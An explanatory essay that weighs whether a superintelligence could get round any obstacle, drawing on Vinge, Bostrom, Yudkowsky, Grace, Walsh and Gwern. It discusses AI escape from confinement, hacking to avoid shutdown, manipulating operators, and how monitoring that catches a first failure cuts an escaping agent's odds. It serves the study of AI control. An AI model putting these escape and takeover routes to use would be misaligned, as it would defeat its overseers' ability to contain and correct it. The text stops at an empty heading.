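# Can enough intelligence get round any obstacle? How to judge the claim about superintelligence

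## The assumption and where it comes from

Much of the writing on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence rests on the assumption that a machine far cleverer than people would find a way round any obstacle they put in its path. This assumption is the usual reason for doubting that an isolated computer, close monitoring or an off-switch could contain such a machine. Critics reply that some obstacles may have no way round them, however clever the machine is.

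Most later disputes resemble one from the early 1990s. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, had argued that people could safely examine and use the results of superhuman machines by imposing rules on them or physically confining them. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, called confinement "intrinsically impractical" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with only a thin data link to their masters, who think a million times more slowly. He argued that, given years of its own time, such a prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. At that ratio, ten years for the prisoner would be a little over five minutes for the masters.

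Vinge does not say what the advice would be. Someone on Drexler's side can agree that the prisoner has years to think and still ask how Vinge knows that any such advice exists. The masters might accept only answers they can check, or refuse on principle to act on anything that affects the locks. Someone on Vinge's side can answer that the prisoner has had time to think of something that neither side has. Both replies are reasonable, but neither settles whether such advice exists.

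A *superintelligence* is an AI system that far exceeds humans, including large groups of experts, at nearly every cognitive task. This definition follows *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers at Google DeepMind. By the report's rough threshold, a superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and would do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, does not qualify because it is superhuman in only one domain. An *obstacle* is anything that stands between an agent and its goal, whether a law of nature, missing knowledge, lack of means, or an opponent. A *route* is a course of action that would reach the goal despite the obstacle.

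The definition ranks performance without establishing which goals anyone can reach. If the best human team would always fail at a task because no route exists, a superintelligence can fail just as surely and still be a superintelligence. So even if the machine beats everybody at "getting out of this vault", it doesn't follow that it gets out, because even a tiny chance of escape is better than a human team's zero chance.

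### The main statements

The British mathematician Irving John Good (1966) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He meant a machine that would greatly outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good's argument covers only one obstacle, the difficulty of building a cleverer machine. Even for that obstacle, it doesn't establish how much better the next design would be once a machine surpasses human designers.

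Good left open whether people could control an ultraintelligent machine, and hoped the machine would help answer the question. His best-known sentence calls the first such machine the last invention that man need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". (A collection of his sayings on organism.earth omits this condition.) Vinge, who quotes the condition, thought Good had not followed his own idea through, because such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

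Vinge's own case is more limited than the phrase "intrinsically impractical" suggests. His example of the locked house is about physical confinement. He made a different argument against rules built into the machine's mind. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would leave the machine clearly less able than machines without them, and that human competition would then favour the dangerous models. In that argument, the barrier fails because people choose to build machines without it, not because a machine gets round it.

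He also saw that speed has limits. Vinge doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. The same doubt applies to his prisoner. A faster mind still finds only what a mind of its kind can find, so the prisoner can escape only if human-level thought could find a way out given enough time. Vinge admitted that it is hard to say precisely what a mind that is better, and not merely faster, would be like.

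*The Power of Intelligence*, a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers how our ancestors might have looked to an outsider five million years ago. Other animals had claws, shells and venom. Our ancestors had fingers too weak to break a tree, bodies far too cool to melt metal, and no conceivable access to anything as small as DNA. An observer would have ruled out steel, nuclear weapons and genetic engineering. That reasoning would have been sound given the means these creatures already had, but it would have missed that they would make new ones, including money and guns. Yudkowsky concludes that the brain can search through chains of cause and effect and "find a road to the seemingly impossible".

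The word "seemingly" is important here. The essay gives a strong reason to distrust the feeling that no route exists, especially when the supposed obstacle is a lack of means, but no reason to think that a route always exists. (Its stated target is the idea that an AI could do nothing interesting over the internet until a programmer built it a robot body.) Its history also lists only successes, which an enormous number of people achieved over a very long time, and leaves out what people with the same brains tried and never managed. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski has since made the opposing point with the example of Einstein trying to get an unwilling cat into its carrier.

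In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, asked which abilities would matter to an AI that wanted to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, gives his list with the uses he had in mind:

| Ability | What the system could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals, overcoming opposition |
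| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support, steering what others do |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning the money that a takeover needs |

Bostrom calls these "superpowers", and a system has one only if its ability substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of the world's civilization. The statement that a system with the hacking superpower could break through its keepers' security is therefore almost true by definition, because the keepers are part of that civilization. It isn't entirely so, since greater hacking skill doesn't create a network connection where there is none. The list doesn't establish whether any system would get that far ahead of everyone else combined, which is the substantive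 question.

Bostrom's takeover scenario illustrates the assumption. He stipulates that the AI will not adopt a plan so stupid that people today can already see how it must fail. This is a fair warning against films in which the machine loses through an elementary blunder. But the stipulation only rules out bad plans. It doesn't guarantee that a good one remains, and in a well-guarded position there might be none. Bostrom's general conclusion is more careful and allows that a barrier could hold. He expects a superintelligence to turn the Earth's resources to its own goals, at least if it has no intellectual peers and people have not arranged effective safety measures beforehand.

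In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to an earlier step in the argument, from intelligence to power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans great physical power. Davis answers that the much larger increase before humans evolved had no such effect. The machine may therefore compare to us as an elephant does to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but no mastery. A commenter below the summary raises a related doubt, that a better way of storing and passing on knowledge may have set humans apart more than better general reasoning did.

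Both points are objections to inferring power directly from intelligence. They are weaker against a definition based on performance, like that of Genewein and colleagues. An elephant would not meet such a definition relative to mice, because it does not outdo every team of mice at what mice do. A system that outdid every team of experts at persuasion, engineering and computer security would have a good deal of power if it could act at all, so Davis's question becomes how it would get to act.

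The most forceful recent statement is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that if anyone, anywhere, builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and present understanding, everyone on Earth will die. For this to happen, the system must end up with goals its makers did not intend, and it must win the conflict that follows. The second step relies on the assumption. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that one can foresee who would win without foreseeing how, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a strong chess program without being able to predict its moves.

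This is a much bolder claim than Good's. The claim is that humans would lose with the means they have, not that every obstacle can be got round. The two propose an international halt to building such systems. The halt would itself be a barrier, but it would act on the builders and be in place before any superintelligence existed to test it.

### Why "possible" is not enough

The broadest argument for expecting a way round any obstacle comes from outside this literature. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that anything the laws of nature do not forbid can be achieved with the right knowledge. He reasons that if a change were impossible no matter what anyone knew, that impossibility would be a regularity in nature. A law of nature, or something that follows from one, would explain the regularity, so the laws would forbid the change.

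Even if the principle is true, it doesn't show that the prisoner in Vinge's house can escape. No law of nature forbids the escape, so someone with the right knowledge could bring it about. But the prisoner may have no instruments to gain that knowledge, or no hands to use it, or it may need a month in which nobody checks the data link and not get one. The phrase "given the right knowledge" doesn't specify who has the knowledge, when they have it, or what means they have to act on it.

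Deutsch's principle faces a harder problem when there is an opponent. The laws of nature permit the prisoner to leave, and they also permit the masters to keep it in. By the principle, either outcome is achievable given the right knowledge, but only one can happen. So we can't tell from the principle alone which side will win. To get from it to the assumption, we have to add that the cleverer side will acquire the relevant knowledge first and be able to use it. The two sides of the debate disagree about this added claim.

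Bostrom has a similar idea, but he states the conditions that the assumption leaves out. He asks how capable an agent must be to eventually colonize and rebuild a large part of the reachable universe, if it is patient, careful about anything that could wipe it out, and free of opponents. According to *Superintelligence 8*, he concludes that the threshold is low and that humanity's present intelligence already exceeds it. The result therefore doesn't require superintelligence. It depends almost entirely on patience and the absence of opponents, and an AI locked in somebody's data centre couldn't count on either.

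### What the dispute is really about

Hardly anyone defends the claim that intelligence can overcome any obstacle. Genewein and colleagues write that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and they list limits ranging from the speed of light to the time that experiments take. Bostrom assumes the same kind of limit when he estimates what a civilization could one day reach. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could get to about 6 × 10^18 stars before the expansion of the universe put the rest permanently out of reach.

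It helps to separate two claims. The *strong claim* is that every obstacle can be got round and that a sufficiently intelligent agent will find the way. The *practical claim* is that a superintelligence would probably get round the obstacles people can put in its way. A critic who cites the speed of light refutes the strong claim but not the practical one, since nobody proposes to rely on that limit to contain an AI. Defenders make the opposite mistake when they answer a question about a particular obstacle with general praise of intelligence, as if the strong claim were true. Genewein and colleagues add a caution that applies to both sides: it is hard to predict from the known limits whether a superintelligence could do some concrete thing, such as cure ageing.

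The practical claim matters first because it affects how far safety can depend on barriers. Bostrom separates methods that limit what a system can do from methods that shape its goals. If the practical claim is right, confinement, monitoring and shutdown mechanisms can do little more than delay a superintelligence, and safety has to come from its goals or from not building it. If the claim fails for some barriers, those are worth building, because they would still work even if the attempt to shape the system's goals had failed.

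The practical claim also matters for the likelihood of *takeover*, meaning that an AI system or group of systems gains power that humans cannot take back. To take over against human resistance, a system must both try and succeed, and the claim is relevant to whether it would succeed. Someone who rejects the claim for a given barrier has reason to lower their estimate of the likelihood of takeover, but only to the extent that they expect the barrier to exist. Vinge's point about competition is relevant because the people who could build the barrier may decide that they would lose too much by doing so.

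## Stating the claim so that it can be judged

Even the practical claim is too vague to test. "The obstacles people can put in its way" could mean a locked room or an international treaty, and "get round" could mean succeeding within an afternoon or within a century. Two people can agree on every fact about a machine and still reach opposite verdicts because they interpret these phrases differently.

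The looseness also makes it easy to switch from one claim to the other in the middle of an argument. Suppose an engineer proposes to keep a superintelligence on a computer with no network connection, and to accept only yes-or-no answers from it. A sceptic replies that the machine would be far better than any human at finding ways out, and so would get out. That follows only if there is a way out. The strong claim would guarantee one, but the sceptic would probably reject that claim if someone stated it openly. The engineer can make a similar mistake by arguing that because some prisons are escape-proof, this one is too.

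Stating the conditions prevents this. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect an AI catastrophe, Yudkowsky accepts that there are theoretical limits on how much a mind can learn from evidence, though he thinks they are very high. One such limit is that one bit of new information (the answer to a single yes-or-no question) can eliminate at most half of the probability spread over the competing hypotheses. Ten such answers could therefore pick out one hypothesis from about a thousand equally likely ones, and no mind could reliably do better. He also limits his claim about what a powerful system could do to a system with at least a "medium-bandwidth channel" to the world. This is a practical claim that states part of the system's starting position.

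### Existence, discovery and execution

An agent can get round an obstacle only if a successful route exists, the agent finds it, and the agent follows it in time with the means it has. Intelligence contributes very differently to each of these conditions.

A route *exists* from a given starting position if some course of action available to the agent there would reach the goal. Imagine a prisoner who can do nothing except type a thousand characters a day to a guard. The possible messages are the same whether the prisoner is dull or brilliant. A dull prisoner could in principle type, by luck, any series of messages that would lead the guard to open the door, and a brilliant one can't get the guard to open it if no such series exists.

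Intelligence can seem to create options when it finds ones that were already open. The weak-fingered ancestors in Yudkowsky's example had no way to melt metal, and their descendants built furnaces. Building a furnace was an early step on a longer route that had always been open to creatures with hands, clay, fuel and an enormous amount of time. Intelligence helped people find that route and follow it.

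The definition also makes the critic's case harder. It counts every possible message, however strange or hard to find, so saying that the prisoner has no route means saying that nothing anyone could type would ever sway that guard. Critics will often have a stronger argument if they say that the prisoner couldn't identify the right messages without knowing the guard, or that the guard would be replaced before the messages took effect.

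Intelligence matters most directly in *discovery*, though even a superb searcher needs information. *Execution* depends only partly on intelligence. A cleverer agent times its moves better and recovers from surprises, but it can still lack the hands or the undisturbed month that Vinge's prisoner might need.

### A plan that meets every requirement

*Why I don't believe in doom*, a dialogue posted on the forum LessWrong, argues against the belief that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with roughly human ability across the board) would kill everyone within days, weeks or months. When an imaginary questioner brings up an Einstein-like brain that runs a thousand times faster and never tires, the author answers that even this mind is not guaranteed to find a plan that is likely to work and likely to kill everybody, with almost no room for error or retaliation. The author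 adds that a machine that valued its own survival would see the risks and might wait, perhaps for years, during which people could build other AGIs and set them to work on safety.

The argument depends on a plan having to meet all the requirements together. Fast plans tend to be conspicuous, for example, so many plans may meet most of the requirements while none meets them all. Each added requirement rules out some plans, and greater intelligence searches the remaining ones more thoroughly but doesn't restore those ruled out.

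The author compares the task to beating AlphaZero, a program that plays Go at a superhuman level, after giving it a 20-stone handicap, meaning 20 extra stones on the board before play begins. The author holds that even a god-like player with infinite computing power would lose. The comparison is good, but its conclusion is less certain than it seems. The position would surely be hopeless against perfect play, but AlphaZero isn't perfect. A player with unlimited computing power and a copy of the program could work out its response to every move and search for a game that it loses. Nobody has shown that no such game exists. So even here, the answer depends on whether the opponent has a weakness and on what the challenger starts with.

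The comments below the post contain several good replies. One commenter grants that almost any plan can go wrong, and asks how likely that is for the version an AGI would devise, with redundancies and fallbacks. The same commenter points out that waiting is risky too, since people might build a rival with different goals or replace the machine with its next version. This is a serious problem for the post. Its author treats a near-zero risk of failure as a fixed requirement, but an agent that expects deletion next week would do well to accept poor odds. (Poor odds are still poor, of course. The reply makes an attempt more likely without making it more likely to succeed.)

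Another commenter thinks it "basically certain" that an AGI could hack enough computers to make itself impossible to shut off. It could then try every plan at once and would need only one to work, so getting caught would no longer matter. But this argument assumes that the AGI has already overcome the most important obstacle. Others object that the electricity would fail without people to keep it running, and that industry is too far from full automation to replace them. One reader calls a plan sketched in the thread "magical thinking" and puts the chance of failure at a single step at 99.999%. Neither this reader nor the commenter who is "basically certain" gives a calculation.

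A third complaint, which is partly right, is that "it just might be impossible" is too vague to discuss. The author first denies that anyone could tell a doomed world from a safe one in advance, then puts the probability of the safe one at 99.9%, and finally agrees that hearing a "bulletproof" plan would probably change their mind. That is a test, but it is too strict for judging a risk, because a plan with an even chance of success would be alarming even though it is far from bulletproof.

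The thread also shows the slide between the two claims. The author notes that an AGI escapes from its box only if the box is not good enough and the AGI is powerful enough, and suggests that people might design very strong boxes. One commenter answers that an AI able to teach a person something useful could also persuade that person to do something bad. It might, but the fact that a channel can carry a useful lesson doesn't show that any message would corrupt this particular reader. Another commenter handles the issue better by ranking systems by their output channels: none, a single yes-or-no answer, a text box, a robot body. Each step up makes the system more useful and less secure. This commenter thinks even the yes-or-no channel is arguably unsafe, but the disagreement is now about a particular channel.

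### What a claim has to fix

The writers in this exchange often talk past one another because they make different assumptions. Anyone who claims that a barrier would or would not stop a superintelligence needs to specify five of these assumptions.

| To fix | What the post assumes | What various commenters assume |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The death of every human | Humans losing control of the future |
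| Starting position | Left open; perhaps a very strong box | Control of many hacked computers |
| Time allowed | Days, weeks or months | Years, or far longer |
| Opponents | People, later with other AGIs to help them | People whose other AGIs the first one has sabotaged or absorbed |
| Bearable risk of failure or exposure | Almost none | Whatever beats waiting, or any amount |

Changing one entry, such as the time allowed, can reverse the verdict. One commenter imagines a planet where nanotechnology and biotechnology are physically impossible, and argues that an AI there could still win by first ruling some of the people and having them build factories for robots. If that is right, the lack of those technologies would prevent a takeover within a month but not within fifty years. The post's author, who argued only against a quick takeover, could accept all of this.

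The claim "An AI would escape from any box" leaves almost everything unspecified. A more specific claim is that a superintelligence running on one isolated computer would, within a year, have a copy of itself running on a machine its operators don't control. It can send text to two operators, has no allies outside, and will lose power at the first escape attempt they detect. People may still disagree about this claim, but they can look for where they disagree by asking whether the computer has any physical means of sending data out, what the operators do with the text, and how well the operators detect escape attempts.

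### Closed games and open worlds

In noughts and crosses, correct play by both sides always ends in a draw. The explainer *What is Vinge's principle?* describes this as a ceiling on how good anyone can be at the game. Even a superintelligence could not force a win against a careful ten-year-old, because no winning strategy exists.

Most situations that matter are less tidy. *Rich domain*, an unfinished page on the reference site Arbital, defines a domain as rich relative to our intelligence to the extent that its possible strategies are too many and too irregular for us to search out all the best ones, and its known workings don't let us easily rule out that someone could reach a given goal. Its spectrum runs from noughts and crosses, then chess and Go, all treated as pure logic, to noughts and crosses in the real world, and on to the human brain, the internet and the world at large. Real-world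 noughts and crosses comes after abstract Go because a real player has options beyond the legal moves, such as bribing the opponent.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, describes what this does to prediction. An agent is *cognitively uncontainable* in a domain when we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board. In the wider world the novice can contain it easily, knowing that it won't reach out and upset the pieces. (What reassures the novice there is the program's lack of an arm, which is a limit on execution.)

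Yudkowsky accepts that a perfect player can only draw at noughts and crosses, but he adds that the machine might make its transistors act as a radio, get onto the internet, and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player. The radio has a precedent. *Rich domain* mentions an evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves designs by repeated variation and selection without any planning, which used transistors to form a radio as part of making a clock circuit. Hardware can contain routes that its designers didn't consider, and that is a good reason to distrust any claim that a machine is confined to its game. This doesn't show that every chip can transmit or that a receiver is in range, but an engineer can check both.

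The definition of a rich domain concerns what *we* can rule out, so it supports uncertainty about whether a route exists, not confidence that one does. Chess is rich for human players, yet a player with only a king left cannot checkmate anyone, and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel has made a wider argument from no-win positions. *Rich domain* recommends that people working on safety assume a smarter agent could exploit the tiniest loophole, and that they flag every point at which they rely on it having few options. This is sensible advice for a designer, because overlooking a route could do great harm, but it is not an estimate of how often loopholes exist.

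In a stronger kind of uncontainability, the agent wins by using facts we don't know. Yudkowsky's example is an air conditioner. People in the eleventh century could have understood cooling a house with river water, but a sketch of an air conditioner would have meant nothing to them, because they lacked the facts that explain why it works. The example is a fair warning against dismissing a route because we can't recognize it. It also shows that discovering a solution can be far from carrying it out, since a household that understood the sketch perfectly would still have had no electricity or refrigerant.

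### A plan with five steps

An invented example helps show where the two sides differ. Suppose a plan has five necessary steps, and the agent has an 80% chance of completing each step once it has completed the ones before. The chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

If the agent instead gets two independent tries at each step, a step fails only when both tries fail. The chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so each step has a 96% chance of success and the whole plan has a chance of 0.96⁵, or about 82%. But if the first failure exposes the agent and its opponents shut it down, it gets no second try, and the plan's chance of success returns to 33%.

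| Invented assumptions | Chance that all five steps succeed |
|---|---|
| One try per step, 80% each | 33% |
| Two independent tries per step, failures stay hidden | 82% |
| Two tries per step, an even chance that a failed first try ends the plan | 53% |
| Two tries per step, the first failure ends the plan | 33% |
| One try per step, 95% each | 77% |

A critic who multiplies the odds of each step in a plan has judged a single rigid plan. An agent that can retry unnoticed does much better, and so does one skilled enough to raise its odds at each step from 80% to 95%. But the gain from retrying depends on failures staying hidden. Opponents who notice the first failure and act on it cut the agent's overall chance of success from 82% to 33% without making any single step harder. Someone who asks only whether the agent could defeat each barrier separately can easily miss this benefit of monitoring.

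The word "independent" matters just as much. An 80% chance might mean that the step usually works and sometimes fails through bad luck, in which case another try helps. Or it might mean that we are 80% sure the step is possible at all. In that case, whatever made the first try fail will make the second fail too, and the plan's chance of success stays at 33% even if nobody is watching.

The same reasoning applies to the commenter's idea of trying every plan at once. Ten independent plans with a 33% chance each would give about a 98% chance that at least one succeeds. But if all ten need a power supply that keeps running without human workers, and the agent has a 20% chance of getting one, the chance that at least one plan succeeds is at most 20%. Someone who relies on the number of plans has to show that they don't share a weak point.

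### How much intelligence is worth

Defenders tend to expect good odds at every step because they expect intelligence to make up for whatever else the agent lacks. Katja Grace (2022) questions this in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, as one of several gaps she finds in the argument for existential risk from AI. She agrees that intelligence helps an agent gain power, other things being equal, but so do money, social standing, allies, evident trustworthiness and freedom from discrimination, and an AI system might have little of any of these. The usual argument assumes that a lead in intelligence will eventually beat any lead in these other resources, and she knows of no reason to think so.

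Grace separates two ideas that are easy to confuse. The first is that if Charlotte has more control than David now, she will tend to have an even greater share of it later. The second is that if Charlotte is only more intelligent, she will end up with the greater share even though David starts with more of everything else. The case for takeover by an AI that starts with nothing needs the second idea, and evidence that power leads to more power doesn't support it.

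Most of her evidence is about people. Those with an IQ of 130 apparently earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected politicians seem to be only slightly cleverer than their voters, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. She expects the objection that humans are too alike for such comparisons to show much, and answers it with the example of chess, where the gap between mediocre and excellent human play is large compared with the range below mediocre play.

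This is decent evidence that a moderate lead in intelligence doesn't overwhelm other advantages, but weak evidence about a very large lead. Income is also a poor measure of power, and many clever people aren't seeking power.

Grace's other main point is that humans owe their power largely to shared and accumulated knowledge. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the oceans. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century. So we shouldn't expect a machine somewhat cleverer than one person to produce what a whole society produces.

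But Grace defines a superhuman system as "somewhat cleverer" than people. Genewein and colleagues set a rough threshold for superintelligence at outperforming tens of thousands of coordinated experts, which is close to the scale of the Manhattan Project. Grace's point about individual minds loses most of its force against such a system, but her point about money, allies and trust does not. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that her objections are either answered by existing work or disappear under a slightly different version of the argument, in which people keep building more capable systems until some of them could overpower humanity. This version addresses the objection that the first lead would be small, but it leaves open how much people's defences would improve in the meantime, perhaps with help from other AI systems.

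Grace also asks how much room there is above human performance, which she calls "headroom". Noughts and crosses has none, and forks have very little, because a fork is already about 95% as good as it can be. There is more headroom in work limited by thinking time, and in contests, where success depends on being better than the opponent. She guesses that there is a lot overall, but doesn't think this is obvious. If extra intelligence helps most in contests, that favours the claim's defenders, since containing a hostile machine is a contest. But opponents adapt. In one of the futures she sketches, advertising becomes much better, and soon so does resistance to it.

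In Grace's view, the outcome depends on quantities that the usual argument leaves out. She thinks AI systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems as capable as a million present-day civilizations probably could. She considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern but doesn't see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely. In another of her imagined futures, AI systems own nothing, can't vote, aren't paid and are distrusted everywhere, which on balance keeps them from gaining much power. But they are very persuasive and nobody can stop them from communicating, so there is a constant risk that people will willingly give them power.

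## Checking whether logic, physics or computation rules a route out

The surest way to rule out a route is to show that it would break a law of logic, mathematics or physics. A *hard limit* is an obstacle set by such a law, and no agent can remove it, however intelligent. Genewein and colleagues tabulate limits that would apply to any superintelligence. The main ones are below, with textbook figures for the physical limits.

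| Hard limit | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Speed of light | Sending a signal faster than about 300,000 km a second (a message to the Moon and back takes about 2.5 seconds) |
| Landauer's principle | Erasing information without using energy (at room temperature, each bit costs at least 3 × 10^-21 joules) |
| Bremermann's limit | Computing faster than about 10^50 bits a second for each kilogram of computer |
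| Bekenstein bound | Storing unlimited information in a finite space with finite energy (one kilogram within a radius of one metre can hold about 3 × 10^43 bits) |
| Halting problem | A program that can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will ever stop |
| Gödel's theorems | A consistent set of axioms, of a kind that a program could list, that settles every question about whole numbers or proves its own consistency |
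| Computational complexity | Solving certain kinds of problem quickly in every case, however large they get |

The table by Genewein and colleagues also covers experiments that have to run in real time, and imperfect measurement, which limits prediction. Their earlier caution that such limits rarely settle whether a concrete feat is possible applies to the whole list, partly because nobody knows what such feats require. Bremermann's limit is certain, for example, but to rule out a cure for ageing with it, someone would have to know how much computing the cure takes, and nobody does.

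### Guessing a key

Guessing an encryption key is one of the few feats whose difficulty we can calculate. A 256-bit key is a string of 256 ones and zeros, so there are 2^256 possible keys, or about 1.2 × 10^77. Suppose a machine tries 10^30 keys a second, which is about a trillion times the number of operations that the fastest supercomputers perform in a second. Trying every key would take 1.2 × 10^47 seconds, or about 4 × 10^39 years. The universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old. On average the machine would find the key halfway through, after about 2 × 10^39 years.

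Intelligence doesn't help with plain guessing either. If the key is truly random, every guess is equally likely to be right, so a smarter guesser needs just as many tries on average.

It is less obvious which limit makes the search hopeless. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit, could perform 10^77 operations in about two minutes, so that limit alone doesn't rule the search out. Landauer's principle is more restrictive. If each guess erases a single bit at room temperature, the search uses as much energy as the Sun gives off in about 3 × 10^22 years. But the principle applies only to erasing information, and in theory a computer can avoid erasing any. A quantum computer could do the search in roughly 2^128 steps instead of 2^256, but it would have to take most of them one after another. At a billion steps a second, that would still take about 10^22 years.

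The figure of 4 × 10^39 years depends on mathematics and on a generous assumption about what anyone could build. Even large changes to that assumption would not change the conclusion, since a machine a trillion times faster than assumed would still need about 4 × 10^27 years.

### Making the limit irrelevant

The standard reply is that an agent that wants to read a message doesn't have to guess the key if it can learn what the message says some other way. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, accepts that even an extremely advanced AI would face hard limits, such as the difficulty of guessing random passwords. He thinks an AI is unlikely ever to break such a limit, and more likely to find an unexpected way to invalidate the assumptions behind the limit or behind the system that relies on it.

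The sum above assumes that the key is random, that it stays secret, and that the cipher has no weakness that would make guessing unnecessary. Lohn points out that most encryption in use is not provably secure, and that experts only believe it is hard to break. He thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI could break it unless people switch to provably secure methods, which such an AI might help to design.

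Lohn's other example is software with a mathematical proof of its security. Even a superintelligence can't break such software directly, but the proof relies on assumptions, such as the hardware working as described. This also helps defenders, who can concentrate on protecting those assumptions, a smaller job than protecting everything.

His remark that attackers can't send data out faster than the connection allows shows how a defender might use a hard limit. Suppose an AI system takes up a terabyte (10^12 characters), and its only link to the outside carries a thousand characters a day. The system would need about 2.7 million years to send out a full copy of itself, so it can't copy itself over that link, even if compression makes the copy a hundred times smaller. But the system might have a second link that nobody has noticed, or a goal that needs only a short message.

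The reply is a good reason to check assumptions, but it doesn't prove the strong claim. "The agent will invalidate some assumption" is true only if the agent can invalidate at least one from where it starts. A truly random key that nobody ever discloses is possible, and we can't use number theory to find out whether the people guarding a particular key are that careful.

### How far away the limits are

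A hard limit may be too distant to matter. The computer scientists Toby Walsh and Roman Yampolskiy disagree mainly about this. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) argued against the idea that machines will redesign themselves and grow exponentially more intelligent. He still expected them to pass the human level in 30 or 40 years.

Walsh's "limits of intelligence" argument starts with physics. Any thinking machine is limited by the speed of light and the uncertainties of quantum mechanics, although he grants that an electronic machine probably has far more room within those limits than a brain. He adds that other limits emerge from complex systems and are not derived from basic laws. His example is Dunbar's number, based on a pattern linking the brain size of primates to the size of their social groups, which suggests that a person can maintain between 100 and 250 stable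 relationships. Intelligence might have a similar limit, but Walsh sees no reason to think that it is either close to the human level or far above it.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answers that the limits certainly exist but may be too far beyond our reach to matter in practice. He is probably right about the physical limits. A common rough estimate puts the brain at 10^15 operations a second, and Bremermann's limit for an object of its mass is about 10^35 times higher. Raw speed isn't intelligence, but a machine could improve on the brain enormously before reaching a physical limit. This comparison doesn't cover Walsh's emergent limits, because nobody has an estimate of where those would be.

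Some of Yampolskiy's other replies are weaker. He suggests that the constants of physics may change over time, but that gives little reason to expect anything of a machine built this century. He also suggests that quantum computers, or hypothetical machines that compute what ordinary computers can't, would avoid most limits of computational complexity. Quantum computers speed up some tasks, but an ordinary computer with enough time can compute anything they can, so neither can solve the halting problem. Nobody has shown that physics permits the hypothetical machines. He argues more convincingly that a machine doesn't have to solve unsolvable problems to count as superintelligent, since there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty.

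This matters for judging barriers. A hard limit protects people only if it lies below the ability that the agent needs.

### Why complexity bounds are weaker than they look

Walsh's other argument from limits concerns *computational complexity*, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The standard example is a puzzle about n switches, each of which can be on or off. Every rule of the puzzle names up to three of them and a position for each, and a setting obeys the rule if at least one of the named switches is in its stated position. Finding a setting that obeys every rule is called 3-SAT. Trying every setting takes 2^n attempts, so each extra switch doubles the work. A computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more switches this way in the same time.

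That looks like a severe limit on what greater computing power can do. The writer Ramez Naam has used similar reasoning to argue against a sudden explosion of machine intelligence. Suppose the effort needed to design a mind grows with the square of that mind's intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That successor would be about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it.

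*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the writer known as Gwern, explains why such arguments prove much less than they seem to. Complexity results usually concern exact answers and the worst case, which is how long a method takes on the hardest example of a given size. An agent with a practical goal rarely faces the worst case and can often accept an answer that is nearly right.

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Twenty cities already allow about 6 × 10^16 round trips. Yet according to Gwern, people have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest, which is close enough for a delivery company.

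An agent can also replace a hard problem with an easier one. Gwern gives the example of a warehouse robot that can't find its way as well as a human worker. Its owners can paint lines on the floor instead of solving machine vision. Gwern also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that robots trying to defeat humanity would only need better rules of thumb than ours, not fast solutions to every hard problem.

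Walsh anticipated part of this reply. He granted that most complexity results concern the worst case and that AI relies heavily on rules of thumb, but added that these have limits too. The switch puzzle shows he is right. If every rule mentions three different switches, setting each switch by a coin flip satisfies seven-eighths of the rules on average. Johan Håstad proved that no fast method can guarantee noticeably more, even when some setting obeys all the rules, unless fast methods exist for a huge range of other problems thought to be hard.

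Most of Gwern's objections also don't apply to encryption. Its designers want every message to be hard to read, so they look for problems that are hard in the typical case and choose keys at random. An approximate answer doesn't help either, because with a good cipher a nearly correct key reveals nothing about the message. Complexity therefore gives us little reason to think an AI couldn't plan deliveries well, but much more reason to think it couldn't solve the exact problem an opponent has chosen.

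Gwern argues that a powerful agent can always get more computing power, and concedes that this may not apply to an AI permanently confined to one computer, but then asks "how intelligent could such an AI possibly be if it can't get out?" This is a mistake, because the question assumes that a sufficiently intelligent AI could escape, which is the point in dispute.

### Limits that nobody has proved

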